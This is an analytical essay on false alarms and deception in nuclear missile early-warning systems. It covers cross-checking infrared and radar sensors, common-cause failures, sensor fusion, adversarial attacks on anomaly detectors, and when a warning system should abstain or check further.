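PALLADIUM is evidence that a capable state could create false targets on working military radars more than 60 years ago. But those were air defence radars, and the operation relied on first measuring their power and coverage carefully. To fool a radar that looks for warheads, a false target would have to follow a plausible path through space. Newer radars can also vary their signals in ways that make a replayed echo easier to recognise. Public sources do not show how well these defences work against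 a modern opponent.

Decoys have an equally long history. CSIS's *Countermeasures, Penetration Aids, and Missile Defense* dates the first American study of such devices by the Lincoln Laboratory to 1960, and in 1959 the United States began building a radar in the Pacific to support this kind of work. But a missile carries its decoys with it, so they can make a real attack look larger but can't create the appearance of one unless someone launches a missile.

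*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) suggests in a footnote, without experimental evidence, that for systems that rely on radar, seismic data or emissions, faking a signal may be easier than completely suppressing a real one. This is plausible because one convincing signal can be enough to cause a false alarm, while hiding an attack means suppressing every sign of it.

Within the threat model, laboratory results carry over best to attacks on the data path. Software handles a false launch report the same way regardless of the type of sensor, and an attacker who inserts one into the data path does not have to overcome the distance to the sensor or produce a bright enough signal to trigger it. In November 1979, a test scenario reached NORAD's display even though no sensor had produced a false reading.

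## Checking one sensor against another

In November 1979, NORAD's display showed an attack, but the satellites and radars detected nothing, which revealed that the alarm was false. Dual phenomenology makes this kind of comparison a rule, requiring both kinds of sensor to show an attack before anyone believes it. Hart and Goldwater called it a "fundamental and critical design feature" of the American system and valued it as a cross-check on ambiguous data. *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* (Richter and Tom, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which two sources must confirm an incoming missile before the United States retaliates. Public documents don't make clear whether a president would have to wait for both.

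### Why infrared and radar fail for different reasons

Forden and colleagues describe how the satellites of the Defense Support Program distinguished the heat of a rocket motor from other bright sources. A row of about 6,000 detectors swept across the Earth every ten seconds. They responded only to wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb, so the air removed most of the sunlight reflected from the ground and low cloud. Software then compared each bright square, about a kilometre across, with the same square ten seconds earlier and later. In ten seconds a missile had usually moved to another square, while most natural sources had hardly moved.

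This method fails when something else is bright at the same wavelengths. *Space Watch, High and Low*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the flare of an oil derrick or a fighter's afterburner sometimes registered on the satellites as a launch. Sunlight reflected off high cloud, the probable cause of the 1983 alarm, can also look like a launch. A 2008 post on the blog Arms Control Wonk describes a similar reflection in satellite images of a rocket launch.

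Radar sends out radio waves and measures the echo, so sunlight and heat on the ground don't register as missiles. Its false alarms come from solid objects instead. The Russian radar in 1995 had low resolution and could measure little more than the rocket's altitude and speed, which matched those of a Trident, an American submarine-launched missile. The rocket's burnt-out third stage also trailed behind it much as a Trident's discarded first stage would, and the rocket shed its nosecone at a height and speed similar to a Trident's.

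A bright cloud does not produce a missile-like radar echo, and a dead rocket body falling out of orbit has no burning motor for an infrared sensor to detect. Comparing the two sensors can therefore rule out many false alarms from either one, but a harmless rocket can still trigger false alarms in both.

Two infrared satellites are a weaker check than a satellite and a radar. Hayes explains that, for theatre warning, US Strategic Command gives its satellites the top rating for an area only if two of them can see all of it from different angles. This "stereo" view locates a missile in three dimensions. Like the Soviet backup satellite, it helps against glare but not against a real heat source such as an oil fire.

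### What the second check costs

The main drawback is delay. Infrared satellites miss about the first minute of a 30-minute flight, because the air that absorbs reflected sunlight also hides a missile until it has climbed 10 to 15 kilometres. Waiting for radar takes far longer, about half of the 30 minutes of warning the Soviet Union had in 1983.

American missiles also need time to escape an attack. The National Security Archive published a 1975 report from RAND, a research organisation that advises the US military, which estimated that Minuteman missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after a president decided to launch them. A president who waited for radar confirmation 15 minutes before impact would therefore have about eight minutes to assess the warning and decide, compared with about 22 minutes if acting on the satellites alone.

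Missiles fired from submarines allow even less time. Forden and colleagues estimated in 2000 that missiles from an American submarine in the Atlantic could destroy Moscow less than ten minutes after Russian radar first detected them. In the Pacific, a gap in Russian coverage could have meant no warning.

The second sensor may also be missing in places. Strategic Command rates infrared and radar coverage of a threat area separately, and 75% coverage is enough for the top rating. If each system covered 75% of the area, as little as half of it might have coverage from both.

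The United States also has satellite sensors for nuclear explosions, but they have nothing to report until the first warhead has gone off.

### How much a second sensor is worth

In the illustrative example, an alarm from one classifier was only about 0.6% likely to be real. Suppose that the system now has two channels, one infrared and one radar, and raises an alarm only if both do. Each detects 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. If their errors are independent, the calculation is as follows:

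- Both channels detect 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98%, of attacks.
- Both raise a false alarm on the same harmless event once in 10,000 × 10,000 events, or one in 100 million.
- The likelihood ratio is 0.98 divided by one in 100 million, or about 98 million.
- The odds of an attack after a joint alarm are 98 million to 1.622 million, or about 60 to 1.

A joint alarm is therefore about 98% likely to be real. But requiring both sensors to agree means the system misses 2% of attacks instead of 1%. It also makes an attack easier to hide, because defeating either sensor prevents a joint alarm.

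Now suppose that one harmless event in 100,000 sets off a fault that affects both channels. This is a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats several safeguards meant to be independent. It produces joint false alarms a thousand times as often as coincidence does. The likelihood ratio falls to about 98,000, and the chance that a joint alarm is real falls to about 6%. The table shows the same calculation for other rates.

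| Harmless events that make both channels raise an alarm through a shared cause | Share of each channel's false alarms that this represents | Chance that a joint alarm is real |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 98% |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 85% |
| 1 in 1 million | 1% | 37% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10% | 6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100% | 0.6% |

Two sensors can thus disagree on 90% of their false alarms and still provide far less protection than they seem to. Adding a third sensor with the same fault would leave the figure at about 6%.

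Testing can't easily show that shared faults are rare enough. To be 95% confident that they affect fewer than one event in 100,000, engineers would have to observe about 300,000 harmless events without seeing a shared fault. At 1,622 events a year, that would take 185 years. Simulation is faster, but it includes only the shared causes that somebody thought of. Engineers therefore have to base most of the case for independence on the design, by tracing everything the two channels share.

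### What two sensors can share

Sensors that rely on different physics can still depend on the same equipment, people or data further along:

- They may share a message path. In 1980, the satellites and the main radar for submarine-launched missiles, PAVE PAWS, sent their data directly to all four command posts. Data from every other radar went only to NORAD, which passed on its analysis. The other three posts therefore had no radar evidence about intercontinental missiles except through NORAD's equipment, which included the multiplexer that failed that June.
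- They may share software or a clock. A bug in one tracking program can create the same false track from both sets of data. Timing errors can also do great damage when software combines sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, cites an experiment in which delaying a car's lidar by a single frame reduced its accuracy at detecting objects by 88.5%.
- They may share training data. Suppose engineers label radar tracks as missiles whenever the satellites reported a launch at the same time. If the satellites were wrong, the radar classifier learns their mistakes and will later appear to confirm them.
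- They may face one deceiver who can reach both.

Makers of self-driving cars have often assumed that nobody can attack all of a car's sensors at once. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) disproved this with a 3D-printed object that neither the camera nor the lidar detected. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes later work in which one object attacked camera, lidar and radar together. Hiding an object is the opposite of a false alarm, but Khan and Hasan's phantom cars and pedestrians show that software can also accept a false object when the data from both sensors match.

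Researchers have tested combined sensors much less than single ones. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on car perception, and only six of them covered attacks on the step that combines the sensors' data. Sixteen proposed a multi-sensor defence, often without evidence that it would stop the attack they described.

A deceiver may not need to fool both sensors, because a second sensor checks only what it can measure. *Safety in Embodied AI* describes an attack on lidar alone that compromised all eight perception programs in the test, including some that also used a camera. The false lidar points were consistent with the camera image. A single camera measures direction well but distance poorly, so it could hardly show that an object's distance was false.

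Missile warning has a similar weakness. An infrared satellite can confirm a launch, but it loses sight of the missile soon after the motor burns out. If someone waited for a genuine test launch and then falsified the radar data, the satellite data would appear to confirm part of the false report. As with a single sensor, attacking the data path would probably be easier for an intruder, especially where the two data streams meet.

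### When software merges the sensors

Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors into one result. Khan and colleagues distinguish early fusion, which combines raw or lightly processed data before the software looks for objects, from late fusion, which compares the objects that each sensor's software has found. Many recent systems combine the data between these two stages, inside a neural network that learns how much weight to give each sensor.

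A fused score can hide disagreement between sensors. Suppose the infrared data favour an attack by 10,000 to 1, while the radar data count against it by 10 to 1. Multiplying the two likelihood ratios gives 1,000 to 1 in favour of an attack. If each sensor's data instead favoured an attack by about 32 to 1, the result would be about the same. Starting from even odds, the software would display a probability of 0.999 in both cases, even though the radar contradicts the satellite in the first. Dual phenomenology is supposed to reveal that kind of disagreement.

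Learned fusion may also depend mostly on one sensor without anyone having chosen this. In *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) used recorded street scenes to test five programs, two that detect objects and three that estimate distance. They altered either the camera images or the radar data, leaving the other unchanged. Mild vertical blur in the camera images lowered the two object detectors' scores by 20% and 14%. Adding false radar points equal to half the number of real ones lowered the scores by only 2% and 7%.

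The reason is that such programs usually find possible objects in the camera image and then keep only the radar points that match. This protects well against false radar echoes but limits how much the radar can correct the camera. The results show that a program can take in data from two sensors and still rely mostly on one. They do not give a false alarm rate, because Zhou and colleagues measured general accuracy and did not try to plant a particular false object.

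Attackers can also exploit the sensor with less influence. *Fusion is Not Enough* (2023) describes attacks on programs that combined camera and lidar data but relied mainly on lidar. The attacks altered only what the camera saw. The paper reports that a printed patch on a vehicle could keep such a program from detecting the vehicle.

There is still a strong argument for fusion. Richter and Tom write that it makes errors in any one sensor matter less, keeps the system working if one sensor fails, and can speed up detection. Fusion can also find threats that separate verdicts miss. Suppose a missile with a cool motor and a small radar echo produces a likelihood ratio of 300 in each channel, and each channel raises an alarm only above 1,000. Neither channel would raise an alarm, but the product of the two ratios is 90,000, which is much stronger evidence than either threshold requires.

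If the sensors' errors are independent and nobody is trying to deceive them, multiplying their likelihood ratios uses all the evidence, while reducing each reading to a yes or no loses some of it. Dual phenomenology gives up some sensitivity to protect against a sensor that is badly wrong. This tradeoff is more worthwhile when deception is more likely.

Limiting how much any one sensor can contribute keeps some of both advantages. If the fusion software capped each sensor's likelihood ratio at 10,000, one sensor alone could not raise the probability of attack above about 0.6% in the illustrative example, however extreme its reading. Both together could still raise it to 98%, and the cap would not reduce the weight of the weak signals from the cool missile. The cap would not help against false alarms from a cause that affects both sensors.

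### Chinese research on fusion

China has infrared satellites and large early-warning radars, so it could apply dual phenomenology. In an April 2026 analysis for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Richter and Tom conclude that it probably does not. They think China prefers to reduce false alarms with better technology, because rules that require extra confirmation would slow its response to an attack.

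Richter and Tom's evidence comes mainly from Chinese technical papers. Researchers connected with a missile test complex in Xinjiang tried to detect ballistic missiles faster and more automatically by combining data from several sensors. Other military researchers used AI-assisted models to combine a missile's measured characteristics into a single output. Richter and Tom also cite a 2018 analysis of 904 Chinese technical writings on AI. The Chinese writers worried mainly about missed attacks, unlike American military analysts. In 2025, a Chinese official received praise for removing security measures that slowed command and control.

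Some of Richter and Tom's evidence points the other way. Chinese military researchers have studied what causes false alarms in infrared satellites and how to suppress them. A writer in the armed forces' newspaper used the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 to argue against automated retaliation. Richter and Tom also think China is unlikely to have an automated retaliation system.

They admit that a high-confidence conclusion is difficult, and that data fusion does not prove that dual phenomenology is absent. Signs of a safeguard would include using fused results only to advise officers, assessing each type of sensor separately ("dual algorithms"), and more discussion among leaders about false alarms. They found few of these signs in Chinese publications.

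This absence is fairly weak evidence. Research papers show what engineers are studying, which may differ from what crews use, and a government has little reason to publish its rules for nuclear retaliation. Even the American instruction on missile warning became public only after a freedom of information request. The papers are better evidence that any officer with a few minutes to decide may be tempted to prefer one confident answer to two that need comparing. The Pentagon's September 2026 request for fused, confidence-scored alerts could create the same temptation in the United States.

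### Keeping the evidence separate

A warning system can combine data from several sensors and still keep an independent check if it shows each sensor's separate verdict beside the fused score. The separate classifiers need different training data and, as far as possible, different software. Zhou and colleagues propose something similar for cars: programs that can work from the camera alone, mainly from radar, or from both, and that shift between these modes as a sensor becomes less reliable. They have not yet built or tested this.

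They also suggest measuring how far the sensors disagree. For two estimates of the same quantity, *a* and *b*, with uncertainties *σ*ₐ and *σ*ᵦ, the measure is roughly

disagreement = |*a* − *b*| ÷ (*σ*ₐ + *σ*ᵦ)

Suppose the satellite data predict that a missile will rise above the radar's horizon 600 seconds after launch, give or take 20, and the radar first detects something at 720 seconds, give or take 5. The 120-second gap is 4.8 times the combined margin of 25 seconds, so either the two sensors are probably tracking different objects or one of them is wrong, but the ratio does not show which. Comparing each sensor's readings with what its own earlier data predicted may help, since the readings may depart suddenly from the expected path when an attack on the sensor begins, although a patient deceiver could avoid this by altering them gradually.

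Crews also need a record of each piece of data's provenance, which is where it came from and what has happened to it since. Without this record, one detection can look like two. Strategic Command's network sends the same report over a fast link and over a slower one that is more likely to survive an attack, so a program has to recognise and delete the duplicate. In theatre warning, a crew can also mistakenly report one missile under two track numbers, which is called a "double release".

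After the false alarms of 1980, NORAD added a check number to its messages. The number is calculated from a message's contents, so it stops matching if a fault changes them. This works well against a failed chip, but an intruder who writes a false message can calculate a new number for it. To protect against deception, the sensor must attach a cryptographic signature to its data that others cannot forge. Even a valid signature proves only that the data came from the sensor, which may have detected a decoy or a bright cloud.

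Direct feeds let officers compare the central system's picture with data that never passed through it, as they did in 1979 and 1980. The comparison is worthless if the same fusion program draws both displays, so officers need to be able to read the feeds without the central software.

Finally, the software should check whether any expected signals are missing. In 1995, the Norwegian rocket crossed the path that American missiles would take to Moscow, and a warhead exploding there could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack. But Russian satellites monitoring the American missile fields detected no launches. Forden and colleagues think this helped persuade Russian leaders that the rocket was probably harmless.

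A sensor's silence is valuable only when the sensor is known to be working. In the illustrative example, suppose radar raises an alarm but a satellite that detects 99% of attacks detects nothing. The odds of an attack fall by a factor of about 100, from 0.6% to 0.006%. But a few years after the Norwegian launch, so many Russian satellites had failed that the US Congressional Budget Office estimated the rest could watch for at most 17 hours a day. If a crew did not know whether its satellite was watching, silence would reduce the odds only by a factor of about three. Each sensor therefore has to report continuously that it is working and which area it covers.

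### Weapons that one sensor sees poorly

Dual phenomenology suits ballistic missiles, which have very hot motors and then travel high above the horizon on predictable paths. Cruise missiles and bombers give off much less heat and can change course, which Richter and Tom argue makes them hard to confirm with infrared satellites. Ordinary satellite images are an alternative, but a Chinese analyst they cite admitted that tracking stealth aircraft requires more images than people can keep up with. Hayes doubts that the American system, even with AI, can give early warning of cruise missiles, drones and other autonomous vehicles, because its designers concentrated on ballistic missiles.

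If the rule still required two kinds of sensor, the system would miss many of these weapons, but accepting one would remove its protection against false alarms. The best compromise is probably to let one sensor be enough for sending up fighters or preparing air defences, since commanders can reverse those steps, while still requiring confirmation from a different kind of sensor for nuclear retaliation. Chinese military writings seem to follow a similar division, since they treat detecting cruise missiles and stealth aircraft as a task for air and missile defence, with little sign that it would trigger a nuclear counterattack.

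Better sensors would still leave some ambiguity about these weapons, because many can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead. A Chinese expert argued in 2022 that nobody can tell which kind a Tomahawk cruise missile is carrying in flight. An infrared satellite and a radar could agree completely about the missile's path without showing which warhead it carries.

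## What to do with an input that fits no known pattern

An infrared satellite and a radar can agree about an object of a kind that was in neither classifier's training data. A classifier trained only on missiles, forest fires and sunlight will still score a pipeline explosion, because the score depends only on which of the three the explosion resembles most. The designer therefore has to decide in advance what the system should do with an anomalous input.

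### Four policies

One policy is to treat every anomalous input as a threat. Soviet air defence did something close to this on 1 September 1983, when it shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people on board. Chatham House, a British research institute, describes how ground controllers were tracking an American spy plane when the two aircraft's paths crossed and the radar picked up the airliner instead. A fighter pilot reported flashing lights, which were odd for a spy plane, but the report raised no alarm on the ground. This policy also makes deception easy, because a fake only has to be strange enough and doesn't need to resemble a missile.

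Treating anomalous inputs as harmless avoids these false alarms, and in peacetime it would almost always be right. But an attacker could exploit this rule by using a missile with a new kind of motor or an unusual flight path, which the system could dismiss as unknown but harmless. An enemy with a new weapon might benefit even without trying to deceive the system.

Under the third policy, abstention, the classifier makes no decision and passes the case to another sensor or a person. A deceiver can exploit this by sending so many odd inputs that nobody has time to check them all, so the design has to account for the operators' workload. An attacker could also make a real attack look odd so that the check delays the response.

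The system can report how unusual an input is separately from its threat score. Suppose one hot spot looks half like a missile and half like a fire, while another looks like nothing in the training data. A single score of 0.5 for both would hide the difference. With two numbers, an officer can see that the first case is ambiguous and the second is new. A deceiver would then have to control both numbers, but might still make a fake look familiar or a real missile look like a malfunction.

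Separate reporting does not determine what to do next, so it works best with abstention. The designer then needs a rule for when a check is worthwhile.

### When a further check is worth its cost

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) traces research on classifiers that may abstain to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition. In 1970, Chow published a general rule for abstention, which follows from comparing expected losses.

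Suppose a false alarm and a missed attack each cost 100, and a further check costs 1 and always gives the right answer. If the probability of an attack is *p*, the expected costs are:

- 100 × (1 − *p*) for raising the alarm, because the alarm is false with probability 1 − *p*
- 100 × *p* for staying silent
- 1 for checking

Checking is cheaper than staying silent if *p* is above 0.01, and cheaper than raising the alarm if *p* is below 0.99. The classifier should therefore abstain between those two values. In general, the rule is to abstain when

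cost of check ÷ cost of missed attack < *p* < 1 − (cost of check ÷ cost of false alarm)

In the illustrative missile example, an alarm from one classifier was about 0.6% likely to be real. With the losses above, that probability is too low to justify even a check. If the loss from a missed attack were 10,000 instead of 100, the lower limit would fall to 0.01%, and a check would be justified.

Real checks are sometimes wrong. If this one gave the wrong answer 5% of the time, whether or not there was an attack, its expected loss would rise from 1 to 6, and the range of probabilities in which abstaining is best would shrink to between 0.06 and 0.94. A deceiver who can fool both the classifier and the check makes the check less valuable in the same way.

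A bigger difficulty is that Chow's rule needs a trustworthy *p*. If the classifier is well calibrated on ambiguous inputs, such as a hot spot that could be a missile or a fire, it can supply *p* for them. But for an input unlike anything in its training data, its score may be meaningless. The designer then has to estimate *p* from what earlier anomalies turned out to be.

None of the 3,850 missile display conferences that Hart and Goldwater counted over 18 months ended in an attack, but that record is too short to rule out a rate as high as about 1 in 1,300. At that rate, holding a conference each time makes sense if missing an attack is at least 1,300 times as bad as holding a conference, which it surely is. The estimate also assumes that future anomalies will resemble past ones, and a deceiver may deliberately make them different.

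### When the check uses up scarce minutes

The calculation so far assumes that the check causes the same loss whether or not an attack is under way. In missile warning, the check does harm mainly through delay, which matters only if the attack is real. Suppose that waiting adds a loss of *D* during a real attack, for example because some bombers no longer have time to take off. The expected loss from checking becomes 1 + *D* × *p*, and the limits change as follows.

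| Added loss if the attack is real (*D*) | Abstain when *p* is above | Abstain when *p* is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 20 | 0.0125 | 0.825 |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.66 |
| 80 | 0.05 | 0.55 |
| 98 or more | Never | Never |

As time runs out, the upper limit moves much further than the lower one, so most of the cases the system would have checked become alarms and only a few become dismissals. A deceiver who wants an alarm therefore benefits from appearing late.

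A mistaken nuclear launch would be far worse than starting bombers' engines by mistake. If the loss from a mistaken launch were 10,000 and the other losses stayed the same, the upper limit at *D* = 80 would be about 0.99 instead of 0.55. Between those two limits, someone deciding whether to launch should keep checking, while someone deciding whether to start bombers' engines should already have acted.

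A reversible step can also allow more time for checking. In June 1980, bomber crews started their engines while officers compared the displays, so a real attack would have destroyed less during the check. If such a step cut *D* from 80 to 20, the upper limit would go back up from 0.55 to 0.825, ignoring the small drawback of the step itself.

The means of checking may not last either. Hart and Goldwater warned that submarine-launched missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts, so the whole system might work only briefly. For the Soviet case of 1983, Chatham House gives an estimate of eight to 15 minutes for all checks. Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. At those odds, with the values in the table, a reliable check is worth making for any *D* below 98.

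### How software recognises the unfamiliar

Before a system can apply any of these policies, it has to notice that an input is anomalous. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection. The software calculates an anomaly score for each input and compares it with a threshold of its own, separate from the alarm threshold. Most methods look for one of three signs:

- Low confidence. If a classifier gives a hot spot 0.40 for missile, 0.35 for fire and 0.25 for sunlight, the hot spot may be none of them. This fails when the classifier is confident far from its training data, as many neural networks are.
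- Distance. The software compares the network's internal description of the input with its descriptions of the training examples, and measures how far away the nearest ones are.
- Instability. The software alters the input slightly and observes how much the output changes. Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio (2026), in *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing*, add random noise to make 25 copies of each input, on the theory that scores for unfamiliar inputs vary more.

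Engineers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass and the other 5% are flagged as anomalies by mistake. A warning centre that examines 1,622 events a year would make about 81 unnecessary checks, which a crew could handle. A network detector that examines a million records a day would produce 50,000 false alarms daily.

The usual measure of an anomaly detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen familiar one. On a scale of 0 to 100, a perfect detector gets 100 and random guessing gets 50. A result near 0 means an attacker has reversed the ranking, so unfamiliar inputs get lower anomaly scores than familiar ones.

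### How well detectors hold up under attack

Anomaly detectors can work very well when nobody is trying to fool them. *HALO* (Lyons Keenan, Erfani and Leckie, 2025) tested whether image classifiers trained on small photographs of animals and vehicles could recognise other pictures as unfamiliar. An ordinary detector scored 99.7 on photographs of house numbers. An attacker was then allowed to change each pixel by up to 8 steps on a scale of 255, about 3% of the brightness range. The score fell to 4.2 when the attacker made familiar pictures look odd, and to 0.0 when the attacker made odd pictures look familiar.

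HALO trains the classifier on attacked versions of both familiar and unfamiliar pictures. Stoica and colleagues instead add their noise test, ROSS, to an existing classifier without retraining it. The table gives AUROC for both methods against attacks of the same size.

| Method and unfamiliar pictures | No attack | Familiar made to look odd | Odd made to look familiar |
|---|---|---|---|
| HALO, house numbers | 94.6 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
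| HALO, photographs of other animals and objects | 83.4 | 66.9 | 67.5 |
| ROSS, average of six sets of pictures | 86.6 | 59.1 | 58.8 |

HALO does much better on house numbers, which look nothing like animals, than on pictures similar to its training data. When the attacker altered both the familiar and the unfamiliar pictures, its score on the similar pictures fell to 48.9, no better than guessing. *RODEO* (2025) reports results in the same range for a related task, with scores of 87.4 without an attack and 69.3 under a standard strong attack.

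Making a detector more robust to attacks also makes it less accurate when there is no attack. HALO scored about five points lower than the ordinary detector on unattacked images of house numbers. In one version of ROSS, a little noise gave a score of 91.2 without an attack but only 18.9 when the attacker disguised odd pictures. With ten times as much noise, the scores were 58.8 and 50.5. The attack lowers the score less in the second setting, mainly because the score without an attack is already low.

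A warning system needs protection against both odd inputs disguised as familiar ones and familiar inputs made to look odd, and protecting it against one does not protect it against the other. Lyons Keenan and colleagues tested ATOM, an older method whose developers had trained it only against the first attack. On photographs of places, ATOM scored 59.2 against the first attack and 5.2 against the second. In missile warning, weakness to the second attack would let an attacker make real launches look like malfunctions.

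Designers also hope to recognise adversarial examples that start from ordinary inputs. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) compared their detector with 15 others on four large image classifiers. TriScore had the best average score on every classifier, but those averages were only 62 to 72, even though the attackers targeted only the classifier and ignored the detector. On the classifier where TriScore did best, a threshold that caught 95% of altered pictures would also have flagged 71% of unaltered ones. Gursoy and Mansard say the method does not withstand an attacker who also targets the detector.

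Kalita and Singh (2026) tested such an attacker in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*. Their detector makes six mild changes to a picture, such as a small rotation or a blur, and checks whether the classifier's answer stays the same. The detector scored 81 against an attacker who ignored it, and 98% of those attacks changed the classifier's answer. Against an attacker who put great weight on evading it, the detector scored only 9, but just 6% of the attacks still changed the answer. An attacker who balanced fooling the classifier with evading the detector succeeded 70% of the time, while the detector scored 67. Kalita and Singh tried only one way of combining these two aims, so a stronger attack may exist.

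In *Learning to Verify* (2026), a newer detector did better than its rivals when the attacker targeted each one directly. Detectors that relied on confidence or on the network's internal features let far more attacks through. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 models and found that performance depended heavily on which detector was paired with which model. Even without an attack, one method in Gursoy and Mansard's comparison scored 89 on one classifier and 67 on another. A published score is therefore a poor guide to how a detector will perform on a missile classifier.

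All these tests used photographs, and the strongest attacks assumed full access to the software, so an outsider trying to fool a satellite would have a harder task. The results support using anomaly scores to catch accidents and new natural events, but they give little reason to treat a low score as proof that nobody has tampered with an input.

### Why detection is no shortcut

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that recognising a doctored input is only slightly easier than classifying it correctly, even though the detector just has to notice that something is wrong.

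Suppose a detector withstands changes of up to 8 units to a certain input, meaning that it either gives the right answer or refuses to answer. Anyone could use it to build a classifier that always answers and withstands changes of up to 4 units:

1. Give the altered input to the detector. If it answers, accept the answer.
2. If it refuses, search all inputs within 4 units for one that it does answer. The original, unaltered input is within 4 units, so the search must succeed.
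3. Accept the answer for whichever input the search finds. That input is at most 4 + 4 = 8 units from the original, and within that distance the detector never gives a wrong answer.

The proof also works in reverse. A classifier that withstands changes of 4 units gives a detector that withstands 8. Refusing to answer therefore at most doubles the size of the attack a system can withstand, unless researchers also find better ways to classify altered inputs. The search in the second step could take impossibly long, so the proof doesn't provide a practical way to build a classifier. But Tramèr argues that a lack of computing time probably isn't the obstacle to building robust classifiers, so a very strong claim about a detector deserves as much suspicion as the matching claim about a classifier.

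Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. The results reported for 12 of them implied a classifier far better than any known at the time, mainly because most of the detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that took no account of them. One paper's results implied that a classifier could label 75% of pictures correctly under an attack for which the best known classifier managed 30%. Carlini and Wagner had already bypassed ten detectors in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), and several of the 14 later failed against stronger attacks.

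The proof covers only input changes of limited size, so it does not apply to a decoy, a replayed radar echo or a false launch report in the data path, where the deceiver can change as much as the software will accept. A buyer can still use the proof to question any supplier who says a classifier is easy to fool but an added detector makes it safe.

### Guarantees for classifiers that may abstain

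Goldwasser and colleagues proved a guarantee that does cover large changes. Their method trains a classifier on labelled examples. It then takes a batch of new, unlabelled inputs and searches for a second classifier that agrees with the first on all the training data but disagrees on many of the new inputs. Where the two disagree, the training data do not determine which is right, so the method abstains. It repeats this until no such classifier remains.

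Examining inputs as a batch is essential. An attacker who finds a single input that fools the classifier can send it a thousand times, and each copy looks ordinary by itself, so the copies are suspicious only as a group. *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples* (2021) notes that a guarantee this broad is provably impossible without unlabelled test inputs.

With *n* training examples and *n* new inputs, the method keeps two rates below the same limit, with probability 1 − *δ*: the share of new inputs that it classifies wrongly, and the share of unaltered inputs that it rejects. The limit is

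√((2*d* ÷ *n*) × log₂ 2*n*) + (1 ÷ *n*) × log₂(1 ÷ *δ*)

Here *d* measures how flexible the family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in the family can label in every possible way. For a simple linear classifier with nine measurements, *d* is 10. With a million training examples and a million new inputs, the limit for that classifier is about 2%. Lowering the limit to one error in 10,000, the rate in the illustrative missile example, would take more than 70 billion of each. Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that, for some families, no method can do much better.

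Two of the guarantee's conditions are hard to meet in missile warning. The first is that inputs are judged in a large batch. An officer cannot wait for a batch before deciding about one input, although analysts could review a week's data this way afterwards. The second is that identical data always have the same correct answer. A rocket on a test flight and a rocket at the start of an attack may produce identical data, and so may an attack and a perfect deception.

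The method also puts no fixed limit on how many of the attacker's inputs it rejects. If every input in the batch is strange, it may abstain on all of them. This is correct behaviour, but it also helps an attacker who is trying to swamp the operators.

Conformal prediction offers a simpler guarantee. Suppose engineers record 999 ordinary events, rank them by anomaly score, and use the 990th lowest score as the threshold. If the next event is of the same kind, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. Ten of those places are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%. This holds for any anomaly score, even one that detects anomalies poorly.

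A threshold set from calibration events relies on exchangeability, meaning that those events and the new one were equally likely to have come in any order. Kalita and Singh used the same reasoning to certify that mild changes would not alter a classifier's answer. Their guarantee held in all 84 runs, but they caution that the threshold may be too low if the data change. A deceiver violates exchangeability by choosing the input, and one who knows the threshold can design an input to score just below it.

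Three further limits matter to a warning centre:

- The 1% applies to ordinary events. It says nothing about how many strange ones the detector misses.
- The guarantee is an average over all events, so when attacks are extremely rare, a classifier could meet it and still miss every one.
- Low rates need a lot of data. A limit of 1 in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration events, which would take about six years to collect at 1,622 a year. The sensors, and the events themselves, would probably change in that time.

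### Is an odd attack probably an error?

Petrov dismissed the 1983 alarm partly because five missiles made no sense as a first strike. According to Chatham House, he was also suspicious because the computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating under conditions that should have made such a rating impossible. His reasoning may not justify a general rule that an odd attack is probably an error.

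The rule's reliability depends on how often false alarms and real attacks look odd. If we start from Petrov's even odds and assume that 90% of false alarms but only 10% of real attacks look odd, an odd alarm has a 10% chance of being real. If half of real attacks look odd, that chance rises to 36%, which is far too high to dismiss.

Nobody knows what share of real attacks would fit no known pattern, but there are reasons to think it could be large. Planners imagine attacks that resemble their own doctrine, and an enemy who wants surprise will avoid that pattern. An attacker who has read about Petrov might begin with only a few missiles so that the attack looks like a false alarm. Real missiles can also produce strange data by chance. In March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from the Kuril Islands as part of troop training, and one of them generated an unusual "threat fan", roughly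 the area it might reach.

Deceivers also weaken the rule, because they can imitate the expected pattern. With the original numbers, an alarm that follows the expected pattern is 90% likely to be real. If deceivers cause half of all false alarms and always supply that pattern, the probability falls to 62%. Programming the rule into software would make this worse, because deceivers could then learn exactly which pattern to supply.

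An odd input is therefore a good reason to check an alarm, but only a weak reason to dismiss it. It helps most when it suggests a specific fault that officers can test for, as the random twos did in June 1980.

This also suggests an answer to Hart and Goldwater's question whether the crews could have recognised a real attack that came after stray data. On 6 June, false reports kept arriving while NORAD was still looking for their source. A crew that had concluded "this is another error" might have applied that judgement to everything on its screens. The evidence supported the narrower conclusion that messages passing through NORAD's equipment were worthless for the moment. A launch report directly from a satellite would have been as credible as it was the day before. Crews should stop trusting the faulty path but keep watching the others. NORAD did eventually switch to its backup computer.

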